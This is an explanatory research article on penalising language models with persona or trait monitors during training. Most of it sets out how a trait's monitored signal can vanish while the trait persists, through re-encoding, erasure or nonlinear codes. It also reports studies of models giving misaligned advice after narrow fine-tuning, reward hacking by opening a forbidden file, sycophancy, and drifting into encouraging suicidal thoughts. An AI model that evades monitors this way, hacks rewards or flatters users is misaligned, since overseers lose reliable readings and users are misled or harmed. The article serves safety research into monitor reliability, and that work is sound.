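# Training language models against persona monitors: does the trait go, or only its signal?

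## What a persona monitor measures and why training on it is disputed

A persona monitor gives a number for how strongly a language model shows a trait, or for how much that trait has changed since an earlier version of the model. A trait is a stable tendency in behaviour, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), malice, or reward hacking (earning a high score through a loophole in the task). Some monitors compute the number from the model's internal workings and others from its answers. Researchers use them to notice unwanted changes during training. A developer could also penalise the model in training whenever the number rises. Researchers disagree about whether this penalty removes the trait or only stops the monitor from detecting it.

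### How training can change a model's character

A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In the first stage of training, the model learns to continue text from the internet. The resulting base model has no default personality. It mimics the author of whatever text it receives, as Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples. Developers use it to teach the model one consistent character, usually a helpful assistant.

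Both stages rest on the same procedure. The developer chooses a loss, a number that is high when the model's output is far from what the training calls for. For each weight, the computer works out how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The full list of these slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times:

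new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss is low when the model gives high probability to a set of example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, reward signals rate them, and the update makes highly rated answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company updates the models in ChatGPT with supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning.

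This training procedure includes nothing about character unless the developer adds it. If two internal features lower the loss equally well, training does not favour either one. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the root of many unwanted behaviours. A model can therefore pick up tendencies that nobody asked for.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security vulnerability. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new problems. It also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, saying that AI should enslave humans and suggesting a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. Across a set of selected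 questions, it did so 20% of the time, against 0% for the original model. Similar training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for vulnerabilities, for instance for teaching. The researchers therefore hypothesise that the model generalises from the assistant's apparent intent in the examples, and not from the code alone.

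Reinforcement learning can have side effects too, some of them harmless. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces this partly to rewards for an optional "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI applied those rewards only in the Nerdy setting, but the metaphors spread to other parts of its models, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*.

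### Trait directions and projection

While a model processes text, each layer computes a vector, or long list of numbers, for each token. This vector is called an activation. Many concepts seem to correspond roughly to directions in the space of activations, so an activation lies further along a concept's direction when that concept is present. A monitor can find the direction for a trait once, then measure how far along it later activations lie.

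Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, give a clear recipe. They chose seven traits, among them honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy. For each trait they wrote five system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that embody it and five that contradict it, and paired every prompt with the same 30 questions. This gave 150 activations on each side, all from one layer and all from the last token before the model starts to answer. They averaged each side, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length one:

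trait direction = (mean with trait − mean without trait) ÷ length of that difference

A direction found in this way is a difference of means. Both sides use the same questions, so the questions' subject matter largely cancels out in the subtraction.

Real activations in models of this size have several thousand entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the average activation is (4, 5) with the trait and (1, 1) without it. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the trait direction, (0.6, 0.8). To score a new activation, the monitor projects it onto this direction by multiplying matching entries and adding the products. An activation of (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. If the model scored 0.5 on the same prompts before fine-tuning, its drift along the trait is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. A drift metric is any measure of distance from the model's own starting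 point.

Every ten training steps, Nghiem and colleagues ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged the activations and projected the average onto all seven directions. This gave seven drifts for each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training).

The same arithmetic works for a whole character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. They subtracted the average activation across the fully played roles from the model's average activation as its ordinary self, which gave a direction that measures how close a model is to its default assistant persona. They then tracked this measure during conversations, while the weights stayed fixed. In one conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from the assistant end and eventually encouraged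 suicidal thoughts.

A projection measures only how far an activation extends along the trait direction, so any change at a right angle to that direction leaves the score unchanged. In the example above, the activation (0, 2.5) also scores 2.0, although it differs from (2, 1) in both entries.

### What it means to read a concept

Researchers also use probes, small classifiers trained on activations to tell examples with a concept from examples without it. Training a linear probe finds the direction that best separates the two groups, whereas a difference of means gives the direction in which activations shift on average when the concept appears. Fel and colleagues point out that these directions can differ, so a probe that detects a concept well may not show how the model represents it.

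A probe detects a concept if its scores separate positive from negative examples it did not see in training. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect separation. Suppose three sycophantic answers score 2.0, 1.5 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 1.0, 0.3 and 0.1. The sycophantic answer scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

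Nghiem and colleagues fitted a monitor to predict, from the seven drifts, how often a checkpoint gives misaligned answers. On 468 checkpoints from three fine-tuning datasets not used in the fitting, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.989, missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised 5 false alarms. All of these runs used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. On runs that updated all the weights, AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.93, but the monitor missed more than a fifth of the dangerous checkpoints at the same alarm threshold. AUROC measures only how well the monitor ranks dangerous checkpoints above safe ones, so it can stay high when the threshold no longer suits the models being tested.

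A model can also drift without becoming harmful. In another experiment, the same researchers fine-tuned models on either dangerous or sensible answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In the Llama model, the sensible answers produced 72% as much drift as the dangerous ones. Yet across all four models, sensible training left the rate of misaligned answers below 0.5%, while dangerous training raised it to between 7% and 26%. The pattern of drift across the seven traits distinguished the two kinds of training better than the total distance did. The score did not influence training in any of these runs, so the high AUROC is evidence about a monitor used only for observation.

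### Monitors that look at behaviour

A behavioural monitor measures what the model writes, or is likely to write, rather than its activations. Betley and colleagues measured both. To measure what the model writes, they asked it open questions and had GPT-4o rate each answer from 0 (totally misaligned) to 100 (totally aligned). According to the supplement to their article, they counted answers below 30 as misaligned and excluded incoherent ones.

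For the second they fixed the answers in advance and recorded the log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the bad option. One test item advises the user to consider hiring a "therapist / hitman", and they measured the log-probability of "hitman". This picks up changes too small to appear in a sample of answers. If the probability of "hitman" rises from 0.001 to 0.01, a few dozen answers will probably show no change, but the natural logarithm rises from −6.9 to −4.6. Early changes can mislead, however. In an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, log-probabilities shifted quickly whether the model was trained on secure or insecure code, and the two cases began to diverge only after about 40 steps.

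Monitors that read activations need access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of closed models lack. Anyone who can query a model can run a behavioural monitor, but the results are noisy. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the example of a misalignment rate that rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. Because the model's answers vary and the AI judge makes mistakes, the rise may not reflect a real change in the model. The paper recommends first comparing two samples from an unchanged model to see how large a gap chance alone produces.

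Behavioural tests also cover only what the testers thought to check. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and began to withdraw the update three days later. The company's standard evaluations had generally looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

The two kinds of reading sometimes disagree about the same model. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before it answers, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. The internal readings rose steadily with that share, but at shares up to three-quarters the answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice. When he switched the reasoning off, the same weights produced answers that worsened steadily, in line with the internal readings. Llama 3.1 8B, which does not reason before answering, showed no such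 disagreement. Two small models are thin evidence for a general rule, but they show that a model can behave well on a test despite a large internal change.

### A readable concept need not be a used one

A strong internal reading does not prove bad behaviour either. A model must recognise that a request is harmful before it can refuse it for that reason, so a probe for harm may give its highest readings on requests that the model correctly refuses.

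Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, showed that three chat models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. They computed two directions, each as a difference of mean activations. The harmfulness direction came from the last token of the user's request, where activations group by whether the request is harmful. The refusal direction came from the last token of the whole input, after the formatting marks that close the user's turn, where activations group by whether the model will refuse. They then took harmless requests, added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and pushed the activations along each direction. Pushing along the harmfulness direction tended to change the reply from "No" to something like "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction still produced "No".

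When one of these models complied with a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request still mostly resembled those for harmful requests that it refused. Further fine-tuning that taught the models to accept harmful requests barely changed the harmfulness reading. A monitor on the harmfulness direction would therefore have shown almost no change, even though the model's behavior had changed a great deal. Penalizing that direction in training could be worse, since it would work against the model's recognition of harmful requests, which refusal depends on.

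Fel and colleagues generalise the point by distinguishing what a model encodes from what it relies on. A model that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender internally, but this causes harm only if its decision depends on gender.

### What the dispute is about

Suppose a developer adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with the monitor's score. Training can lower this penalty by removing the trait, or by changing what the monitor reads while the trait, or the information behind it, persists. Fel and colleagues call the second outcome circumvention, and many other authors call it obfuscation.

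Both of these outcomes can produce the same score. In the two-number example, sycophantic and honest answers at first differ along (0.6, 0.8). Suppose that after training they differ only along (0.8, −0.6), which is at a right angle to the monitor's direction. Both kinds of answer might then score 0.5, but so could the answers of a model that had lost all its sycophancy.

Training against a monitor can teach a model to avoid detection without the model intending to hide anything. Fel and colleagues chose the word "circumvention" partly to avoid implying intent. They saw the effect in an image classifier that sorts birds. When they penalised its use of the background along one fixed direction, training moved the background information to another. The original loss still rewarded using that information, and the penalty applied to only one direction, so gradient descent could still reduce the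 loss by using others. The same can happen in a language model that has no representation of the monitor.

Those who favour training on internal scores argue that it lets developers specify requirements that examples and rewards leave open. Fel and colleagues report that such training greatly reduced sycophancy, reward hacking and harmful output, and that in most of their settings a newly trained probe could still detect the concept afterwards. Opponents worry that a monitor is informative because nothing has been optimised against it. Training on it may leave the trait in place and make the monitor unreliable, so some researchers want monitors kept out of training altogether. Both sides can accept separate measurements of behaviour as evidence. Fel and colleagues make such measurements because neither a low penalty nor the failure of one detector establishes that the trait has gone.

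## How a trait score enters the training objective

To train against a trait, a developer adds a term to the loss that grows with the monitor's score. Fel and colleagues write the result as

L(θ) = R(θ) + λ × ω(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and L for the total that gradient descent lowers. R is the task loss, which training would lower anyway. In reinforcement learning, it is the negative of the average reward. The violation, ω (omega), is zero when the model keeps the developer's rule about the trait and positive when the model breaks it. The penalty strength, λ (lambda), sets how much a violation counts relative to the task loss.

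Suppose a change to the weights would cut the violation by 0.5 but raise the task loss by 0.1. It lowers the total only if λ × 0.5 is more than 0.1, so λ must exceed 0.2. When the task and the rule conflict like this, a finite λ may leave some violation in place. Often they do not conflict. For example, a coding model can earn full reward by solving the problem or by reading the unit tests, and the task loss is the same either way. Even a small penalty for reading the tests can then favor solving the problem, because the total is lowest when there is no violation.

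The formula contains ω, however, and not the trait itself, so much depends on how the developer computes ω.

### Expression and reliance

A rule can limit how much of a trait appears in the model's outputs or activations (expression) or how much the model's output depends on the trait (reliance). Under a rule about reliance, the model may still represent the trait internally.

Rules about expression and rules about reliance need different measurements. Another model can usually judge expression by reading the text, but it can't judge reliance that way. For example, when a model screens job applications, a judge can see that a résumé mentions the applicant's gender, but not whether the screening model's score would change if the gender were different. To measure reliance, the developer has to examine how the screening model computes its score.

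### Scoring expression in an answer

An expression penalty starts with a reader, the model that processes the answer and supplies the score. At each token, the monitor turns the reader's activation into a trait score, s. A function ρ (rho) converts this into a cost that is never negative, and the costs add up over the answer:

c = ρ(s₁) + γ × ρ(s₂) + γ² × ρ(s₃) + …

The discount γ (gamma) is at most 1, and later tokens count less when it is below 1. The violation ω is the average of c over the answers the model writes.

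One of the losses that Fel and colleagues tested penalizes each token by max(0, 1 + s), where s is the token's score. The penalty is zero for scores below −1, so this loss doesn't push them any lower. Above −1, the penalty increases by the same amount as the score.

The developer can also replace the sum with an average or a maximum. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, of which 99 have a penalty of 0 and one has a penalty of 5. The average is 0.05 and the maximum is 5. Using the average would therefore make the penalty for one flattering phrase in a long answer very small, while using the maximum would keep it in full.

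### Two ways to lower the same penalty

For a single prompt, the expected violation is a sum over all possible answers, where p is the probability that the model writes an answer and c is that answer's cost:

ω = sum of (p × c)

The weights can affect both p and c. The product rule from calculus therefore splits the slope of ω into two parts:

slope of ω = sum of (c × slope of p) + sum of (p × slope of c)

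The slope of p equals p times the slope of log p. Substituting this turns both sums into averages over answers that the model writes, which a computer can estimate from a sample:

slope of ω = average of (c × slope of log p) + average of (slope of c)

The term with log p makes the model less likely to write answers with a high c. The term with the slope of c alters the activations that the monitor reads, so the same answer gets a different score.

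Suppose a model writes a sycophantic answer half the time, with a penalty of 2.0, and an honest answer otherwise, with a penalty of 0.4. The average penalty is 1.2. If the share of sycophantic answers falls to a quarter, the average becomes 0.25 × 2.0 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.8. If the model stays sycophantic half the time but the penalty for those answers falls to 1.2, the average is also 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Users receive fewer sycophantic answers only in the first case.

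When the score is attached, gradients flow through it into the activations, and both terms are present. Detaching the score makes it a constant in the gradient calculation, so only the term with log p remains. The score of a given text can still change during training, because each update alters the model that computes it, but no gradient acts directly on the activations to lower the score.

If the training text is fixed, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the model samples no answers and the log p term disappears. A penalty on activations can then work only through an attached score.

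### Which model reads the answer

Of the models that could supply activations for the trait score, the current model needs the least extra compute because it already computes activations as it generates text. It is also the only one whose activations training can change directly by backpropagating through the score.

A frozen copy is a snapshot of the model from before training. The current model writes an answer, and the copy processes the same text to produce the score. Because the copy's weights never change, a given text keeps the same score throughout training, as long as the trait direction also stays fixed. The model can therefore lower its penalty only by writing something different. The drawback is that the developer has to run a second model on every answer.

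A separate model can also score the trait. It can be a text classifier or a language model that judges the answer, or the developer can read a trait direction from its activations. In one experiment, Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B and scored its transcripts with a larger frozen model, Qwen3.6-35B, using a trait direction found in that model. Like a frozen copy, a separate model receives only the text, so its score cannot reflect anything the trained model represents internally but never writes.

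### A penalty inside the reward

In reinforcement learning, the developer can subtract a detached score from each answer's reward. Fel and colleagues did this in a number game where the model could cheat by opening a file it had been told not to read. They used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to one prompt and reinforces those with above-average reward.

For each of the 32 attempts in a group, they took the highest projection onto the trait direction at any token. They then standardised these scores by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a score of +1 lies one standard deviation above the group's average. The new reward is

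new reward = task reward − effective λ × standardised score

If the effective λ is 0.4 and two answers each earn a task reward of 1, an answer with a standardised trait score of +1 gets a total reward of 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.6, and one with a score of −1 gets 1 − 0.4 × (−1) = 1.4. Training therefore favours the answer with the lower trait score, even though their task rewards are equal.

The penalty does not always outweigh the task reward. If the answer with a score of −1 had failed and received no task reward, its total would be 0.4, less than the 0.6 for an answer that succeeded by cheating. With scores of −1.5 and +1.5, the honest failure would total 0.6 and the successful cheat 0.4.

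In this experiment 0.4 was also the most that the effective λ could be. Fel and colleagues reduced it whenever the task rewards within a group varied less than they had at the start of training:

effective λ = 0.4 × min(1, spread of rewards in the group ÷ initial spread)

If the spread is half its initial value, the effective λ is 0.2, and the two answers in the example end at 0.8 and 1.2. If all 32 attempts earn the same reward, the effective λ is zero, so a group in which every attempt cheated and earned full reward would receive no penalty. The worked example therefore assumes that some of the other 30 attempts earned less.

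Standardising scores within each group has a similar effect. If every answer in a group becomes more sycophantic by the same amount, the standardised scores don't change, so the penalty depends on how an answer compares with others to the same prompt, not on the overall level of the trait.

A trait score can also be the entire reward. Fel and colleagues used no task reward when they trained models to avoid harmful answers. A separate term kept the models' output probabilities close to a teacher model's, which made the models less likely to stop giving useful answers.

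### Penalising reliance

To compute a reliance penalty, Fel and colleagues split the model at one layer. The part up to and including that layer is the encoder, which turns the input into an activation, z. The rest of the model uses z to compute the readout, a single number that represents the decision. For a classifier, the readout might be the score of one class. In their sycophancy experiments, it was the preference margin, which measures how strongly the model favours the preferred answer in a pair over the rejected one.

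They compared several measures of how much the readout depends on a trait direction v of length one. The measure called gradient times input is

ν = (slope of the readout along v) × (projection of z onto v)

and the violation is the average of its square:

ω = average of ν²

The slope measures how much the readout would change if the activation moved slightly along the trait direction. The projection is the ordinary trait score. Their product estimates how much the trait contributes to the decision. Squaring the product penalises reliance on the trait whether it raises or lowers the readout.

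The activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2.0 onto the trait direction (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the readout's gradient with respect to the activation is (1, 0.5). Its slope along the trait direction is 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.0, so ν is 2.0 and the penalty is 4.0 before multiplying by λ. If training changes the gradient to (0.8, −0.6), the slope and the penalty both become zero, although the trait score is still 2.0. An expression penalty on the same activation would not have changed.

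Gradient times input, ν, is a product, so the encoder can also bring it to zero by reducing the projection to zero while the readout stays the same. The model then stops representing the trait along v instead of ceasing to use it. A developer who wants to keep the trait readable can detach the projection, so that gradients flow only through the slope. Penalising the slope alone is simpler and gives the encoder much less opportunity to lower the penalty by removing the trait.

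Whether v is a probe's direction or a difference of means also matters, because a probe can use entries that the trait doesn't move to cancel noise. Suppose the trait moves only the first of two entries, and both carry nearly the same noise. A probe can detect the trait well by subtracting the second entry from the first, so its direction is close to (1, −1). A readout that adds the two entries has no slope along (1, −1), so it would pass a reliance test on the probe's direction even though it depends on the entry that the trait moves. For this reason, Fel and colleagues generally prefer a difference of means, which also gave better results in their bird classifier.

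### Penalising drift

Another approach is to penalise movement away from the model's starting point. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, apply such a penalty to subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that appears unrelated to it. For example, they instruct a teacher model to love owls and have it write number sequences. A student model fine-tuned on those sequences may start to prefer owls too.

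Their corridor penalty allows the student's drift, d, to vary within a band and penalises it outside:

penalty = λ × [max(0, d − upper limit)² + max(0, lower limit − d)²]

Inside the band, both terms are zero and fine-tuning proceeds as usual. Outside it, the penalty grows with the square of the distance to the nearer limit. It applies on both sides, so it also penalises the student for moving too far away from the trait.

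Liu and colleagues call d a probe-space coordinate, but it does not come from a classifier on activations. They compute it from the log-probabilities that the student gives to a fixed bank of answers:

d = w · (log-probabilities now − log-probabilities before training)

The vector w gives each answer a weight, and the dot means multiplying and adding, as in a projection. To find the weights, the researchers run the original model under system prompts that embody the trait and under neutral ones. For every question in the bank, they compare the log-probabilities of answers that express the trait with those of answers that do not. Singular value decomposition, a method for finding the main patterns in a table of numbers, reduces these comparisons to a few dimensions. The weights come from the direction that separates the trait prompts from the neutral ones. For malicious behaviour, the bank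 uses ten system prompts and five families of questions, each with safe and malicious answers.

Suppose the bank has only two answers, "owl" with a weight of +1 and "dog" with a weight of −1. During training, the log-probability of "owl" rises from −3.0 to −2.0, and that of "dog" falls from −1.5 to −1.7. The drift is 1 × 1.0 + (−1) × (−0.2) = 1.2. If the band runs from −0.5 to 0.5, the drift exceeds it by 0.7, and the square of that excess is 0.49. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.05, so the penalty is about 0.025. They set the band's width from the variation between questions in the original model, and recompute the drift every five training steps.

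This makes d a behavioural metric, like the log-probability of "hitman" in Betley and colleagues' test. It is differentiable, but changing the activations lowers it only if the answer probabilities also change. To lower a high score, the student must become less likely to give the answers that express the trait, relative to the other answers in the bank. The corridor penalty sharply reduced trait transfer in most of the settings where ordinary fine-tuning clearly transferred a trait.

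The same score can constrain training without a penalty. In what Liu and colleagues call parameter-update projection, the training code predicts the drift after the next update. If the prediction falls outside the band, the code makes the smallest change to the update that brings the predicted drift back to the limit. For example, if the drift is 0.4, the upper limit is 0.5 and the next update would add 0.3, the correction removes 0.2 of that increase. This method doesn't require choosing λ, but the actual drift can differ slightly from the prediction.

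Drift penalties can also act on activations. Cao (2026), in *Making Your LLMs More Objective*, wanted models to make the same decision about refusing a request whatever personality the system prompt assigns. He measured how each personality shifts the activations for harmful requests, and found that four directions captured 77% to 79% of the variation in these shifts across three models. His penalty compares the current model's activation, with the personality assigned, to a frozen copy's activation for the same request without it:

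penalty = (length of the difference within the trait directions)² ÷ (length of the frozen copy's activation)²

Dividing by the length of the frozen activation makes the penalty comparable between models whose activations differ in size. The penalty has no tolerance band, so even a small difference along the trait directions counts. It applies to harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because a model could otherwise keep its refusals stable by refusing everything.

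### What each form leaves free to change

A detached score, or one from a frozen reader, trains the model towards any text that scores well, including text nobody wanted. In long runs with a frozen reader, Fel and colleagues' models produced moralising passages and repeated refusals, which score low for harm. An attached score allows the same changes to the text, but it also allows the activations behind the text to change, so a sycophantic answer's score can fall while its wording stays the same.

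A reliance penalty lets the trait remain in the activations, and the readout can still use information about the trait that lies along a direction other than v. Periodically recomputing v on the current model narrows this gap, because the penalty then follows the trait when its direction changes. Cao's penalty covers several directions at once but leaves movement orthogonal to them largely unconstrained. He also tested a stricter version that matches the whole activation at the chosen layer. This version leaves a trait less room to move but also restricts changes unrelated to refusal.

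Under the corridor penalty, the model's internal workings can change freely as long as d, the weighted sum of log-probabilities, stays within the band. A rise on one question can cancel a fall on another, and answers to questions outside the bank can change too. Even without a penalty, d does not track behaviour perfectly. When Liu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing training data, the one that produced a slightly stronger preference for tigers produced slightly less measured drift. They leave open whether the fixed coordinate could stop capturing a trait after longer training.

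## How a trait can persist after its score falls, and how to find it

Suppose a model's activation has only two entries, and its answers are more sycophantic when the sum of the entries is larger. The developer's monitor reads only the first entry. Before training, sycophantic answers have the activation (3, 0) and honest ones (0, 0), so the monitor scores them 3 and 0. The developer penalises the score, and training changes the activation for sycophantic answers to (0, 3). The monitor now scores every answer 0, but the entries for sycophantic answers still add up to 3, so the model is as sycophantic as before.

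The developer can find the trait again by computing a new difference of means. Subtracting (0, 0) from (0, 3) and scaling the result to length one gives the direction (0, 1), along which sycophantic answers score 3. This calculation requires known sycophantic answers, which people or another model have to label because the old monitor can no longer pick them out.

Fel and colleagues found three ways in which a monitor's direction can stop detecting a concept during training. In re-encoding, the concept moves to a new direction, as in this example. In erasure, the layer stops representing the concept. In a nonlinear code, the layer still represents the concept, but no single direction separates examples that have it from those that don't. The old monitor fails in all three cases, so its failure doesn't show which one has happened.

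### Re-encoding in a bird classifier

Much of the evidence comes from Waterbirds, a standard test in which an image classifier tells waterbirds from landbirds. Fel and colleagues built a version with 2,066 training images, in which every waterbird appears over water and every landbird over land. A classifier can label all of these images correctly from the background alone, so training doesn't penalize it for ignoring the bird.

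The test images show both kinds of bird on both backgrounds, and Fel and colleagues report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations the classifier handles worst. A classifier that relies on the background does badly on waterbirds over land, so worst-group accuracy measures this behaviour without using activations. When they trained DINOv2, a pretrained vision model, in the ordinary way, its worst-group accuracy was 51.6%.

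They then penalised the classifier for relying on the background. To find the background's direction, they showed each of 64 birds on both backgrounds and computed the difference of means. When they kept the penalty on this original direction, worst-group accuracy rose while the background moved to a different direction. Without a penalty, the background's direction barely changed.

When Fel and colleagues recomputed the penalised direction every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. When they recomputed it only every 5,000 steps, the classifier's reliance on the background grew back between updates. The right interval therefore depends on how fast training re-encodes the concept.

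### Why training rebuilds a blocked concept

To find out what sets that speed, Fel and colleagues analysed a model simple enough to solve on paper. They replaced the penalty with a projection, which deletes the concept's direction from every activation and so acts like a very strong penalty. The model has a linear encoder, which turns the input into an activation, and a linear readout, which computes a prediction from what the projection leaves. The input contains core features, which the developer wants the model to use, and one unwanted feature, x.

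Let u be the vector that the encoder adds to the activation for each unit of x. With the projection in place, one step of gradient descent changes u by

change in u = −step size × (surviving readout weights) × average of (error × x)

The surviving readout weights are the part of the readout left after the projection removes the blocked direction. The error is the prediction minus the correct value.

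The surviving weights have no component along the blocked direction, so training never changes the old encoding, which stays in the encoder upstream of the projection. A new encoding grows in the remaining directions. Since u does not appear on the right-hand side, this growth starts at the first step, even if the projection removed every trace of x from the readout's input.

For example, suppose the correct value is the core feature plus 2x. The encoder writes the core feature along (0, 1) and x along (1, 0), and the readout weights are (2, 1). The projection deletes the first entry, so the prediction becomes the core feature alone and the error is −2x. If x² averages 1, the error times x averages −2. The surviving weights are (0, 1), so with a step size of 0.01 the change in u is

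−0.01 × (0, 1) × (−2) = (0, 0.02)

The encoder now writes x along (1, 0.02), and the prediction depends on x again, with a coefficient of 0.02. Further steps raise this coefficient towards 2.

How fast this happens depends on how useful x is for the task. If the correct value had been the core feature plus 0.2x, the first step would have restored a tenth as much. If x had been useless and unrelated to the core feature, the error would not have correlated with x, and nothing would have grown back. Likewise, a trait that still earns reward, such as cheating on a task that is hard to solve honestly, should return faster than one that earns nothing. But language models are far from linear, so the formula suggests this without proving it.

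In the example, the new encoding of x shares the second entry with the core feature, because gradient descent encodes x along directions that the readout already uses. A second projection aimed at x would therefore delete part of the core feature too. Fel and colleagues saw a similar overlap develop in the bird classifiers when they erased the background's linear encoding again at every step. In DINOv2, the cosine between the background and bird directions rose from 0.04 to 0.39, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction.

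In a language model, each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers read. Fel and colleagues extended their analysis to such networks and found that every layer below the projection receives the same push to rebuild the feature. Layers above the projection can write the feature back into the blocked direction, so keeping it out permanently would require a projection at every later layer. Attention, which copies information between tokens, could also bring the feature in from another position in the text.

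The model takes time to rebuild its dependence on x, so a short training run can preserve some of the benefit. This works best when the core features largely predict x. The model then quickly recovers most of the extra loss caused by the projection, partly by relying more on the core features, and only later shifts weight back to x. If the correlation is 0.95, the formulas give a stopping point at which the model's dependence on x is 53% of its original level and only 2% of the extra loss remains. If x is unrelated to the core features, stopping early gives no such advantage.

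### When the layer loses the concept

In the bird classifier, whether training erased the background depended partly on the penalty's formula. When the formula used only the slope, the average activations for land and water backgrounds moved but stayed apart. When it multiplied the slope by the trait score (gradient times input) and the direction was regularly updated, the two averages merged for each kind of bird.

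Fel and colleagues also varied how much gradient flowed through the score in gradient times input. As they increased it, the original probe kept working up to a threshold, then abruptly failed. A stronger penalty lowered the threshold.

The word "erasure" somewhat overstates the result. In DINOv2, newly fitted linear and nonlinear probes still detected the background with an AUROC of 0.84, down from 0.98 but far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The nonlinear probe beat the linear one by at most 0.02, which suggests that training destroyed part of the information rather than moving it into a nonlinear code. In ResNet-50, an older type of vision network, a linear probe could still read the background throughout under the same penalty. The outcome therefore depends on more than the choice of penalty.

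Erasing information from one layer also doesn't necessarily remove it from the model. If the layer feeds directly into the readout, the readout can use only what remains in that layer, but if more layers follow, the erased information can reach them by other routes.

### A code that no linear probe can read

A nonlinear code stores a concept in how the entries of an activation vary together. Suppose the first entry is +1 for questions about science and −1 for all others. The second entry equals the first when the answer is sycophantic and has the opposite sign when it is honest. Sycophantic answers then have activations (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and honest answers have (1, −1) or (−1, 1).

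The sycophantic and honest answers each average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero. If science questions and other questions are equally common, a linear probe gets an AUROC of 0.5 in every direction. But multiplying the two entries gives +1 for every sycophantic answer and −1 for every honest one.

A later layer can do something close to this multiplication with ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Two such units can compute an absolute value. For entries a and b, the layer can therefore compute

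|a + b| − |a − b|

which is 2 for both sycophantic activations and −2 for both honest ones. The trait is now back in a form that a single direction can read.

Networks contain weak codes of this kind before any training. Fel and colleagues took an untrained ReLU network, erased the linear encoding of a feature and fitted a nonlinear probe to what was left. The probe predicted 94 to 95% of the feature's variation (an R² of 0.94 to 0.95). Repeatedly erasing the linear encoding strengthens the existing nonlinear code and trains later layers to use it. This is slower than rebuilding a linear encoding, because the benefit of strengthening the code depends on how well a later layer can decode it, and both have to improve together.

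### What happens when the projection follows the concept

A linear re-encoding is easy to find, so the natural response is to refit the projection whenever the concept moves. Fel and colleagues tested this in a small network with one ReLU block before the projection and one after it. They trained the network to sort inputs into two classes, with an unwanted feature that helped it tell them apart. They then switched on the projection and trained for another 6,000 steps, refitting the projection at different intervals. The best possible accuracy was 0.806 with the feature and 0.652 without it.

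| Result | Refit every 20 steps or more | Refit every 10 steps or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, R² | 0.90 to 0.93 | at most 0.014 |
| Accuracy just after a new projection | about 0.50 | 0.80 |

With slow refits, the network had time to rebuild a linear encoding. Each new projection then removed it, along with part of the core features, and accuracy fell to chance. With frequent refits, a linear probe could barely detect the feature, but accuracy stayed close to the maximum, so the network was still using it. A nonlinear probe recovered the feature with an R² of 0.99. A developer who checked only with linear probes would have wrongly concluded that the projection had removed the feature.

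These figures come from one run per interval, with one random seed. A further experiment with five seeds shows that the boundary between 10 and 20 steps is not firm. Fel and colleagues refitted every 20 steps, and the network behaved as in the left-hand column for the first 500 steps. After 600 to 800 steps, however, accuracy following a new projection came within 0.01 of the maximum in every seed. By then the linear probe's R² just before a refit had dropped to 0.12–0.27, while the nonlinear probe's had reached 0.95–0.96. A schedule that produces a linear encoding early in training can therefore produce a nonlinear one later.

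The code was useful only because a nonlinear block followed the projection. When Fel and colleagues removed that block and applied a linear readout directly to the activation, accuracy fell to chance and the code stayed weak. Most layers of a language model have many nonlinear layers after them, so this condition is usually met. Training won't necessarily find such a code, though. In their language-model experiments, which refitted one probe after every update, nonlinear probes had little advantage over linear ones.

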